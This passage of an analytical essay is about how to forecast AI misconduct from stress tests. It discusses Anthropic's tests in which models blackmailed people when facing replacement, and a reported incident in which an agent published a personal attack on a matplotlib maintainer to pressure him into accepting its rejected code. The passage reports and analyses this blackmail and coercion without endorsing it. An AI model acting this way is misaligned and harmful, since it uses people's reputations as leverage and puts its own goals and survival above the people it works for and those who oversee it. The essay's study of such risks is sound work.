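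Anthropic's reply is that the tests show what models are capable of doing, which ordinary testing might not reveal before release. It also says that models generally preferred ethical ways of reaching their goals when these were available. The objection and the reply are compatible, because they concern different parts of a forecast:

P(misconduct) = P(situation arises) × P(misconduct | situation).

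The pressure test estimates how often a model misbehaves in one version of the situation, but not how often the situation arises. Suppose a situation like Anthropic's arises once in 10 million tasks. A model with a 96% blackmail rate would then commit blackmail about once in 10 million tasks, and one with a 48% rate about once in 20 million. If the true frequency of the situation could be a hundred times higher or lower, measuring the blackmail rate more precisely would hardly improve the forecast. For a company that uses a model for bookkeeping, the situation may be much more common, since managers often want to hide awkward invoices.

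Real incidents offer some check on these tests. In 2025 Anthropic said that it knew of no case of such behaviour in real use, and that its exact scenarios were unlikely to occur, though similar ones might. Lynch and colleagues describe a later case involving MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives models broad permissions to act for their users. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected the agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it.

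In the blackmail tests, models had already used someone's reputation as leverage over a decision, as the agent did in this incident. The tests could not be used to predict how often this would happen, and the incident doesn't show it either, because nobody has counted the agents that moved on after their code was rejected. A rejected contribution is also much milder pressure than the threat of replacement, so a forecaster who expected such attacks only from models facing shutdown would not have expected this one.
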